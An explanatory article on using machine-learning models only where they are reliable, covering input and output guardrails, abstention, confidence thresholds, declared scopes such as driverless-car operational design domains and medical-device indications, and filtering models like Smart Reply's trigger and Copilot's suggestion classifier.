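# Using an AI model only where it is reliable: input and output guardrails as a response to model uncertainty

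## How a product can use a model on some requests and not on others

A machine-learning model will usually return something for any input in the right format, whether or not it handles that kind of input well. A company that builds a product on the model can run it only on the kinds of request it handles well, hold back results that look wrong or harmful, and do something else with the remaining requests, such as asking the user for more detail or passing the case to a person. A product that works like this has a *conditional design*, and engineers call the checks that sort the requests and results *guardrails*. Some guardrails also protect against people who try to misuse the model, but the more common problem is that the model sometimes gets reasonable requests from honest users wrong.

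### One request from start to finish

Suppose a pet pharmacy runs a chat assistant on a language model. A customer writes that the vet prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives this question as an example of one that a language model should not answer outright, because the dose depends on the dog's weight and the customer hasn't given it.

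The pharmacy has already settled a *declared scope*, the range of inputs and conditions for which a product's makers say people may use the model. Here it covers questions in English about cats, dogs and the medicines the pharmacy sells. Declaring a scope doesn't block requests outside it, so each request first goes to an *input guardrail*, a check that runs before the model and lets the request through or turns it away. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, lists the usual jobs for such a check: confirming that the data have the right format and fall in the expected range, catching malformed or unfamiliar inputs, and filtering content. The guardrail would turn away a question about a parrot. It would also turn away the prednisone question if somebody had written a rule for dosage questions that give no weight.

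Suppose the model runs and guesses a dose of "50 mg" without knowing the dog's weight. An *output guardrail* checks the reply before the customer sees it or another program acts on it. The check might be a rule that blocks any dose unless the conversation includes a weight. Or the guardrail might compare a *confidence score*, a number used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, with a *threshold*, the score below which it stops the reply. If the guardrail stops the reply, the product uses a *fallback* instead, such as asking for the dog's weight or having a pharmacist answer.

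In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out that a check in front of the model works with any model and avoids running the model on requests the check rejects, but often performs worse because it cannot use the model's answer. Developers can also build the refusal into the model, so that "I can't tell without her weight" is one of its possible replies. Declining to answer is called *abstention*, whether the model or a check outside it makes the decision.

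*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines the decision to answer or decline as a single function. Before the model runs, the system scores how answerable the query *x* is, *a(x)*, and how well it fits human values, *h(x)*. After the model produces a response *y*, the system scores the model's confidence, *c(x, y)*, and checks the fit with human values again, *h(x, y)*. The system declines if any score is zero and answers if every score is at its maximum. For all other cases, the designer has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and choosing it is most of the engineering work.

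### Four reasons to hold a model back

Some inputs are ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. More training data will not help, because the ink does not show which digit the writer meant.

An *out-of-distribution input* is one that is unlike the model's training data. A digit reader trained only on Western numerals will still return a digit from 0 to 9 when given a Bengali numeral. Such inputs occur because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, and the inputs or their relation to the right answers change over time, which is called *drift*. More training data does help with these inputs, which is one good reason to distinguish them from ambiguous ones.

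A question can also have no answer in the available material, like the one about the dog. Kirichenko and colleagues list six situations in which a model should not answer outright, including false premises, stale information, missing context and unclear intent. This category overlaps with ambiguity, since a question with unclear intent could belong to either. In practice, deciding how to handle the question is more useful than deciding which category it belongs to. If the model lacks a fact, the product can look it up or decline to answer, but if the user left something out, the product should ask for it.

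A product may also avoid using a model on some requests because a correct answer could cause harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it automatically sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Ordinary benchmark questions are presumably harmless, so many of those fallbacks were probably unnecessary.

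One score rarely detects all four. An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each answer Y given the input X. If it gives 4 and 9 nearly equal probabilities, the case is ambiguous. But that estimate doesn't measure P(X), how common such inputs were in training, so the classifier may well label the Bengali numeral an 8 with high confidence. A method that measures only P(X) can miss ambiguous cases because it doesn't estimate P(Y|X). Hendrickx and colleagues note that a model of the joint distribution P(X,Y) would provide both, but is often too hard to estimate when the input has many features.

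In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) therefore use two scores, one for familiarity and one for likely correctness, and accept an answer only when both clear their thresholds. On a given test set, the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single one, since a team can always set the other threshold so low that everything passes. The size of an improvement therefore matters more than whether there is one. In their image-classification tests, the gain was notable when the foreign images differed greatly from the training set, but marginal in the harder case, when they resembled it.

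Confidence scores for language models have a similar weakness. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 scoring methods on five models. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a key detail, so the only good reply was to ask for clarification. They graded the methods on a scale where 0 means no better than withholding answers at random and 1 means a perfect ranking. The method that did best on the single-answer questions scored 0.64 on them but only 0.38 on a mixture of all three versions, where no method scored above 0.43.

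The scores erred in both directions. When several answers were acceptable, the model's probability was spread across them, so correct answers scored low and a guardrail would block them. When a detail was missing, the model settled on one reading and scored high, so a guardrail would pass bad answers. The five models are no longer recent, but a smaller trial on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline. A separate signal for ambiguity seems to help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports better error prediction with every model and dataset in the study, though the method needs training examples labelled for ambiguity. Confidence scores don't help detect harmful content, because a model can give correct instructions for making a poison with high confidence.

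### Counting what a guardrail gains and costs

A product that receives 1,000 questions might answer 800 of them, 40 wrongly, and decline to answer the other 200. The model would have answered 120 of those 200 correctly.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product gives the answer | 760 | 40 (misses) | 800 |
| Product withholds the answer | 120 (false blocks) | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

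*Coverage* is the share of requests the product lets the model answer, here 80%. *Selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 40 of 800, or 5%. A *miss* is a wrong or harmful result that a guardrail lets through, and there are 40. A *false block* is a request or result that a guardrail stops even though the model's answer would have been acceptable, and there are 120.

Without the guardrail, the error rate would have been 12%. The guardrail blocked 80 of the 120 errors but also 120 good answers, or three good answers for every two errors. That may be acceptable for drug doses but annoying for film recommendations, and it depends heavily on how the fallback handles the 200 blocked requests. Even a perfect guardrail would have blocked 80 good answers at this coverage, because it would have had to withhold 200 answers and the model made only 120 errors.

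False blocks are much harder to count than misses, which tend to surface because somebody complains. When an input guardrail blocks a request, the team has no answer to grade unless it runs the model anyway on a sample of the blocked requests.

A stricter threshold lowers both selective risk and coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The risk–coverage curve plots every available combination of the two. An expert can still look at a withheld prediction as a weaker candidate.

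*Calibration* is a different property of a score. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are correct. A threshold can work without calibration. If every score were half its proper value, the order of the answers would not change, and a team could still withhold the bottom fifth. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that an accurate ranking is often sufficient. Calibration matters when somebody reads the score as a probability, for instance in a rule that no answer goes out below 95%.

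Published error rates are hard to compare because their denominators differ. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. That implies it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered 9%. Its selective risk, which divides wrong answers by right and wrong answers combined, is then roughly 13%. The test's own "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by everything the model did not get right, which gives more than 50% on the same figures.

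### Errors that cluster and errors that do not

In the worked example, the withheld answers were wrong 40% of the time and the others 5% of the time. The whole benefit of the guardrail comes from that difference, and average accuracy doesn't show whether there is one. A model with 88% accuracy might be right 88% of the time on every kind of question, or it might be right 98% of the time on four fifths of its traffic and 48% of the time on the rest. Only in the second case can a guardrail lower the error rate of the answers users see, by withholding answers to the kinds of question the model often gets wrong.

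Models are often less reliable on some kinds of input than on others. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, use the term *error slices* for groups of inputs on which a model errs systematically, such as toxic comments about one demographic group. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, describes a fictional transcription start-up that struggles with noisy recordings, medical diagnoses and speakers of African American vernacular. The start-up could not handle all three problems in the same way. An input guardrail could detect background noise fairly easily. The model transcribed diagnoses wrongly with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would have let those errors through. Turning speakers away by dialect would raise the product's measured accuracy by excluding the people it already served worst.

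Sometimes there are signs of a likely error before the model answers. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) reports that the probabilities a language model assigns to the words of the prompt help predict whether its answer will be wrong.

How much errors cluster varies widely between models. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, collected faulty outputs from five small open models, grouped them by type of error, and had another language model write short filters to recognise each group. On a programming task in TypeScript, three filters caught 75% of the failures of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the full set caught 99%. For Gemma3-12B on the same task, the full set caught 4%. On a task in MLIR, a language for compilers, filters caught 69% of errors from the model they were built from but 24% of errors from other models, so a team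 that replaces its model has to look for the clusters again.

Some weaknesses of recent frontier models are too broad for a product to block every request they might affect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. But 58% of the questions included images, so a product that refused every image would remove about three quarters of the errors by turning away more than half of the requests. The test kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the figures for everyday traffic would be different. Refusing a narrower category, such as counting objects, would work better if the errors are concentrated there.

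Other errors may not be tied to any particular kind of input. The five best models in that test answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed only 86% of question groups when passing meant answering four close variants correctly four times each. When a model gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next, a check that looks only at the question can't separate the right answer from the wrong one.

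If nothing in the input or output distinguishes errors from correct answers, withholding answers is no better than choosing at random. Stopping 200 of the 1,000 questions at random would leave about 96 errors among the 800 answers, still 12%, and would block about 176 correct answers. Most real scores fall between random and a perfect ranking, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes confident errors interleaved with unconfident right answers. A team whose score is no better than random should drop it. The team can instead improve the model or have people check every answer. If it can do neither, somebody has to decide whether a 12% error rate is tolerable.

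### From character recognition to language models

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea to 1957, when C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. In 1970 Chow published what is now called Chow's rule, which weighs the penalty for a rejection against the penalty for an error. The terms "coverage" and "risk" came later, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits the risk–coverage curve to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener in 2010.

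Software engineers take a similar approach. Database designers have long assumed that parts will fail and planned for the system to keep running. O'Reilly's *Build Safeguards for Models*, a chapter of a 2020 handbook, applies this thinking to machine learning, arguing that every model fails on some examples, so the product around it should handle the failures gracefully. Kästner likewise treats a model as another unreliable component, but adds that nobody can write a full specification of what it should return.

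Language models can fail in more ways than a character reader, which picks from a short list of labels. A chatbot can produce any text, and a fluent reply may be false, unsupported or dangerous. Products now tend to put several checks around the model. SE-ML recommends layers of independent guardrails, so that a harmful result gets through only if all of them fail. Making the guardrails independent is the hard part, because two checks that rely on the same confidence score will miss the same errors.

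## Declaring in advance which inputs the model may take

If a model's errors cluster in certain kinds of requests, a team can look for those clusters before launch and exclude those requests from the declared scope. The limit depends on facts about the request, such as its language or the device that sent it, not on the model's confidence. A declared scope can therefore prevent errors that the model makes with high confidence, if the team found them in testing.

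### Admitting one slice at a time

Suppose the pet pharmacy also lets customers upload prescriptions, and a model reads the drug and dose from the image. Before launch, the team collects images with known answers and splits them into groups, called slices, by attributes that will also be available for real requests. The upload form asks for the language and whether the prescription is printed or handwritten, and the software can tell a scan from a phone photo. Other products might split by location or type of customer.

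The team wants an error rate below 2% in every slice it admits. The observed rate isn't enough to go on, because a small test can go well by luck. So the team also calculates a 95% upper limit for each slice, the top of a one-sided confidence interval. If the true error rate were above that limit, a test result this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

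| Slice | Tests | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, printed, scan | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.7% | Yes |
| English, printed, phone photo | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% | No |
| English, handwritten | 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 15.0% | No |
| Spanish, printed, scan | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | No |

The model may take inputs from the slice with nine errors but not from the slice with none, because 60 tests without an error are too few to rule out an error rate of 4%.

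The upper limit for a slice with no errors is the error rate *p* at which the model would have a 5% chance of getting all *n* tests right. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For the Spanish scans, that is 3/60, or 5%.

To get the limit below 2%, the team needs 149 tests without an error, or 236 with one. So the Spanish slice needs only 89 more tests if none of them produces an error, which may be a few days' work. Without that work, the pharmacy would turn away its Spanish-speaking customers because it had tested too little, not because the model reads Spanish badly. This tends to happen to small groups of users.

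The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real traffic. Sixty prescriptions from one clinic that always uses the same template are much weaker evidence than sixty from different clinics. The 5% risk applies to each slice separately. If a team tests twenty slices whose true error rates are all exactly at the target, it should expect to admit about one of them by luck. Redrawing the slices after seeing where the errors fell raises this risk, unless the team tests the new slices on fresh data.

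Once the team has chosen its slices, it can enforce the limit with a few lines of ordinary code. The rule lets a request through if the language is English, the prescription is printed and the image is a scan. A request with a missing value should go to the fallback, since the team has no evidence about it. Anyone can see why a rule like this stopped a request. Such rules work less well for limits on subject matter, such as the British government's decision to limit GOV.UK Chat to published government guidance, because no form field reliably gives the topic of a question.

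### The limits on driverless cars

Companies that build driverless cars call the declared scope an *operational design domain*, or ODD. It lists the roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which the system may drive, usually with a map. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving systems into levels. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving while it is on, and only Level 5 has no ODD limits.

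The current standard for writing an ODD is ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). It arranges conditions in a hierarchy, so makers can replace a vague condition like "bad weather" with a measurable one, such as a rainfall rate. ISO notes in its description that the standard does not cover how to test each condition or how a car should monitor it, so a maker can follow it closely and still have a car that doesn't notice when it has left its ODD.

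Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the conditions in which its cars may drive in California. According to its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), the state approved the latest version in November 2025. Within a mapped area, the cars may drive on every type of road from freeways to driveways, at any speed limit, in all rain and fog, and at any hour. The only excluded weather condition is widespread snow or ice on the road. Under an earlier permit, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the cars only on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, and in weather no worse than rain and light fog. Waymo may add snow next, since its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes its work on winter weather.

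A scope this broad excludes very few trips in California. The narrower limits Waymo sets from day to day probably matter more. The company can restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, in certain weather or around certain road features, without asking the state to change the ODD. The cars also have to detect when conditions go outside those limits during a trip. Waymo says its system can then reach a "minimal risk condition", which generally means stopping somewhere safe, although a stopped car can block a road.

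Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a maker that wants to deploy self-driving cars must identify their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. It must also certify that it designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. Most makers must first have tested for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one.

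Under the 3/*n* rule, if a car drives 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that failure is about one per 17,000 miles. But if one mile in a thousand goes past roadworks in the rain, the test includes only about 50 such miles, and even with no failures on them, the upper limit for those conditions is about one per 17 miles.

Other countries may soon have similar rules. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft emphasised defining the ODD and required makers to keep monitoring their systems after launch, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A draft regulation on approving such vehicles is still pending, and a notice from the United Nations (2026),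 dated 30 July, says it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and bodies object within six months.

Location is an awkward attribute to declare because a city's name is a proxy for all the conditions on its streets. Under a proposal to UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, a maker whose cars move into a new area might not have to change the ODD if the area falls within the existing one and the maker has considered the conditions there. If the traffic laws or local driving behaviour differ from those the maker has shown the system can handle, the maker would have to amend its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe.

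### Medical devices and readable images

A medical device's declared scope appears in its *indications for use*, which state the condition the device detects or treats and the patients it is for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. The indications covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and named a single camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA also advised against screening pregnant patients, because their eye disease can progress very quickly.

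The software can't enforce most of this. A photo of a retina does not show whether the patient is pregnant, so the clinic's staff have to ask. But the software can check whether the photo is good enough to read, for example whether it is in focus and well lit. If it isn't, the operator takes another, and a patient whose photos keep failing goes to an eye specialist. In some clinics, these checks have rejected a sizeable share of images.

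An image-quality check and an indication for use exclude different inputs. The quality check rejects a blurred photo of an eligible adult but accepts a sharp photo of a child's retina, even though the child is outside the indications. A clinic that relies on the software to exclude both will therefore fail to exclude the child.

### What the law requires makers to state

US labelling rules already require makers of medical devices to give adequate directions for use, and the labelling of a prescription device must cover its indications, hazards, contraindications and precautions. For retinal diagnostic software, the FDA also requires instructions on getting good images and a warning against screening for diseases outside the indications. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices describe the model's inputs, its known limitations and its performance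 in different patient groups. Such a description would be close to the table of slices above, but the draft guidance is not binding.

The EU's AI Act sets a broader duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy to expect and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for any group.

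These EU duties do not apply yet. Legislators amended the Act in May 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I, which included medical devices in the Act as published in 2024. The pet pharmacy's assistant is probably in neither group, so Article 13 would not oblige the pharmacy to declare a scope.

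Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow its instructions, whereas US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its indications when they judge that a patient needs it. An American maker can therefore state a device's limits correctly and still expect some doctors to use it beyond them.

### Where declared limits fail

A rule can only enforce a limit on something the product measures, and Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks shows how hard measuring it can be. In April 2026 several of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed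 to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November three more cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

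A rule against driving into roadworks would not have helped much when the cars failed to recognise them, because the cars would have had to recognise the roadworks to follow the rule. A rule against freeways is much easier to enforce, since a map shows which roads are freeways, but it also blocks every freeway trip that would have gone well. A company can add planned roadworks to its maps in advance, and Waymo made changes of this kind after the May incidents. The car still has to recognise closures that aren't on the map.

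Conditions that are fine separately can also cause trouble together. Waymo's ODD allowed all rain and all speed limits. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect affects higher-speed roads, where the cars may slow but not stop. Also on 20 April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on such roads.

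No team can test every combination. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations, and showing an error rate below 2% in each would take more than 150,000 tests without an error. A team has to guess which combinations are dangerous and test those, then narrow the scope quickly when it discovers one it missed.

Some products rely on their users to enforce the limits. Under United Nations rules on driver-assistance systems, drivers are expected to be in control at all times because a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions. Drivers do not always manage this. In March 2019, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the road was outside the conditions for which Tesla had designed the system, because it had cross traffic. The software still let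 the driver switch the system on there. Tesla argued that such limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system because the driver decides where to use it.

The pharmacy's upload form has a milder version of this problem. If a customer ticks "printed" for a handwritten prescription, the image gets past the rule and goes to the model, which misreads handwriting 12% of the time. The pharmacy could word the question more clearly or replace it with software that checks the image for handwriting.

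## Classifiers that decide whether to run the model

Software that checks whether a prescription is handwritten is a small classifier in front of a bigger model. The pharmacy can build it because it already knows that handwriting causes errors. Often, though, a team doesn't know what the difficult requests have in common. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter, warns that a model's mistakes may correlate with characteristics of the input in ways that are not obvious. In that case, the team can collect examples of the model's errors and train a classifier to find the pattern.

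Some classifiers that run before the model do simpler tasks. GOV.UK Chat, for example, sorts questions by type before it answers. The classifiers below are meant to predict whether the model is worth running.

### Learning from the model's own errors

Emmanuel Ameisen, who wrote the O'Reilly chapter on safeguards, calls such a classifier a *filtering model*. To make one for its prescription reader, the pharmacy would go through four steps:

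1. The team runs the reader on 10,000 images with known answers.
2. It marks each reading as right or wrong. Suppose 1,200 are wrong.
3. It trains a small, fast classifier to predict that mark from the image alone. The classifier can't use the reading, because in the finished product it has to decide before there is one.
4. On a fresh set of images, the team chooses a threshold. If the predicted chance of an error is above it, the product skips the reader and goes straight to the fallback.

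Ameisen writes that the main model's training data is enough to train the filter, although the chapter then introduces its code with a test set. Held-out data, which the main model did not train on, is a much better choice. A large model may get nearly all of its training examples right because it has largely memorised them. If it misreads 20 of 10,000 training images, the filter has only 20 errors to learn from, and some of those images may be mislabelled. The 1,200 errors on new images are the kind customers will encounter.

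The filter can also be a language model. *Generalized Correctness Models (2025)* includes a setting in which a language model receives only a prompt and the name of another model, and predicts, "yes" or "no", whether the other model will answer correctly. It is trained on past prompts labeled with whether the answer was correct.

### How much a filter has to block

A filter takes time to run, so it can make a product slower. Let *f* be the time the filter takes, *i* the time the main model takes, and *b* the share of requests that the filter blocks. Every request goes through the filter, and the share 1 − *b* also goes through the main model. The average time per request is therefore *f* + *i*(1 − *b*). Without the filter it is *i*, so the filter saves time if

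*f* + *i*(1 − *b*) < *i*.

Subtracting *i* from both sides leaves *f* − *ib* < 0, or *b* > *f*/*i*. In Ameisen's example, a filter 20 times faster than the model has to block more than 5% of requests.

A filter saves time overall if running it on every request takes less time than the main model would have spent on the requests it blocks. This is often easy to achieve. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) wanted the filter in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* to decide within 10 milliseconds, while the main model took 300 to 400 milliseconds to complete a line of code. Such a filter saves time once it blocks more than about 3% of requests. They also planned to move to server software that waits about 10 milliseconds to group requests, so the filter could run during that wait without adding delay. Saving time is harder when the filter is itself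 a language model. One that takes half as long as the main model has to block more than half of all requests.

But the formula measures only computing time, not whether the filter blocks the right requests. A filter that blocked requests at random would save as much time as an accurate one that was equally fast and blocked the same share. Ameisen therefore recommends letting a few blocked inputs through to check that most blocked inputs are too hard for the model.

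The formula also leaves out the time the fallback takes. If the fallback takes time *g*, the average becomes *f* + *i*(1 − *b*) + *gb*, and the filter saves time only if *b*(*i* − *g*) > *f*. When the fallback is slower than the model, no value of *b* satisfies this. For example, if a pharmacist spends two minutes on each blocked prescription and the model takes a second, the filter can't save time, so its benefit has to come from preventing errors.

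### A filter for text prediction

*Gatekeeper to save COGS and improve efficiency of Text Prediction* (Tiwari, Kola et al., 2023) describes a filter that Microsoft put into production to cut its running costs (COGS means "cost of goods sold"). Without the filter, a text editor sent the user's last 256 characters to a language model after every keystroke and showed the model's prediction only if its confidence score was above a threshold. More than 90% of these calls produced no prediction that met the threshold.

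The team ran the model on over five million pieces of text and trained a small network to predict, from the text alone, whether the score would fall below the threshold. The network is about 4 MB, runs on the user's device and takes 3.5 milliseconds per decision. In tests, it cut calls to the server by 46.6%, but correct predictions saved users 4.5% fewer characters of typing.

The team also tried six hand-written rules, such as never calling the model just after a digit or a punctuation mark. Together the rules cut calls by 22.7% and lost 9.6% of the saved characters, which was worse on both counts. In production, a combination of the network and rules saved about 55% of the cost for a group of web users and lost less than 1% of the saved characters. This was better than any test result, possibly because real typing differs from the encyclopaedia articles, books and news stories in the test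 data.

Using the model's own confidence as the label meant that nobody had to mark millions of predictions by hand. However, this method also labels confident wrong predictions as successes. The gatekeeper can therefore avoid running the model when its prediction would be unconfident, but it can't learn to stop confident errors. Microsoft also has to retrain or retune the gatekeeper whenever the model on the server changes.

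### Smart Reply and the choice of label

In *Pitfalls and Challenges of ML-Powered Applications*, Ameisen gives Google's Smart Reply as an example of a filtering model. Smart Reply suggested three short answers to an email, and the user could send one with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the version in Inbox, an email app that Google has since closed.

Each email went first to a small neural network called the trigger. The trigger scored the email using the words in the message and facts about the sender, such as whether the recipient had them in their address book or had replied to them before. If the score was above a threshold, a larger network looked for suitable replies. The larger network ran on about 11% of messages.

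The trigger had an *AUC* (area under the ROC curve) of 0.854. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Google measured the trigger's AUC on emails that arrived after all the training emails, which is a fairer test than a random split because the deployed trigger also has to handle future emails.

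The larger network chose replies from a set that Google had prepared, rather than writing them itself. To build the set, software took the most common sentences in people's emails and grouped them by meaning, starting from a few hand-picked examples, and human raters checked the groups. The set was meant to exclude replies that had bad grammar, were rude, or might be too familiar, such as "thanks hon!" The product then picked three replies with different meanings. If the best candidates included a yes but no refusal, it replaced the last of the three with a refusal.

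Smart Reply helped to write 10% of the replies that people sent from Inbox on mobile devices. A year later, the share was about 12%, according to *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017). These figures aren't comparable to the trigger's 11%, which is a share of incoming messages. They also describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the trigger contributed to its success.

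The trigger's positive training examples were emails that the recipient had answered from a mobile device, so it predicted whether an email would get a reply, not whether the model's suggestions would be good. Kannan and colleagues mention a newsletter containing the question "Where do you want to go today?" The model could suggest several valid answers, but all of them would probably be useless because people don't write back to newsletters. The trigger would learn to stop this email, while a filter trained on the model's errors might let it through.

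The trigger could make the opposite mistake with an email from a friend who asks how your father's operation went. You would almost certainly reply, but no stock phrase would do. Google wanted the trigger to stop sensitive and open-ended emails too, but it labeled any email answered from a phone as a positive example, however long or personal the reply. The labels also don't change when the model improves. If a new model could handle open-ended questions, people would still answer the same emails as before, so retraining the trigger would not make it more likely to let those questions through.

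Google could tolerate these mistakes because a bad suggestion did the user very little harm. Kannan and colleagues even thought it might help to let slightly too many messages through. The prepared replies also limited how bad a suggestion could be. A product that calculates drug doses has neither advantage, so it needs a label for whether the model was right.

### Predicting whether a programmer wants a suggestion

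Tools that suggest code also have to decide whether to run the model each time a programmer stops typing. The classifier is usually trained on whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. De Moor and colleagues point out that a rejection may mean that the model couldn't produce anything useful, or that the programmer didn't want a suggestion just then. They therefore counted a suggestion as wanted if the programmer had asked for it with a keyboard shortcut, even if the programmer then rejected it.

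Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot and started from the programmer's time. Suppose it takes time *V* to check a suggestion, *L* to wait for it, *E* to edit it after accepting it, and *W* to write the code by hand. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion takes *V* + *L* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Not showing it takes *W*. So showing it saves time only if

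*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*).

If writing the code takes 20 seconds, editing takes 5, checking takes 3 and there is no wait, *p* has to be above 3/15, or 20%. The researchers could hardly predict these times, and their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They settled for predicting *p* and chose thresholds so that the programmer would have rejected nearly all the hidden suggestions.

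The method has two stages. When the programmer pauses, a classifier estimates *p* from the code and the programmer's recent actions. If it is clear enough that the programmer would reject a suggestion, Copilot doesn't generate one. In doubtful cases, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second classifier uses it to estimate *p* more accurately before deciding whether to show it.

The team tested this retrospectively on two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, so no programmer worked with the method. In the test data, programmers had accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The method would have hidden 253 of every 1,000, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It would therefore have removed about 240 of the 775 unwanted suggestions and 13 of the 225 wanted ones. Copilot could have skipped generating 129 of the 1,000.

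At a stricter setting, which requires generating every suggestion first, the method would have hidden 529 suggestions, including 46 of the 225 that were accepted. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the acceptance rate would then rise to 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. It is, partly because their formula deducts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, although the 46 are 4.6% of all suggestions. Subtracting 46 from 225 and dividing by the 471 suggestions still shown gives 38%.

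The classifier predicted acceptance much less well before the model generated a suggestion (AUC 0.631) than after (about 0.79). Some of the missing information was about the programmer. An editor normally cannot detect whether a programmer is thinking, reading documentation or waiting for help. In a smaller dataset from 21 people who had labelled their activity at each moment, adding those labels raised accuracy from 62% to 84%.

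For models that reason at length before they answer, a possible compromise is to run the model briefly and then decide whether to let it finish. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models (2026)* uses a language model's internal state after 48 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) to predict whether the eventual answer will be right. The AUC was 0.758 on answers that the model had not yet stated by that point. The sample contained only 45 wrong answers, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but stopping after 48 tokens would take far less computation than finishing a long answer.

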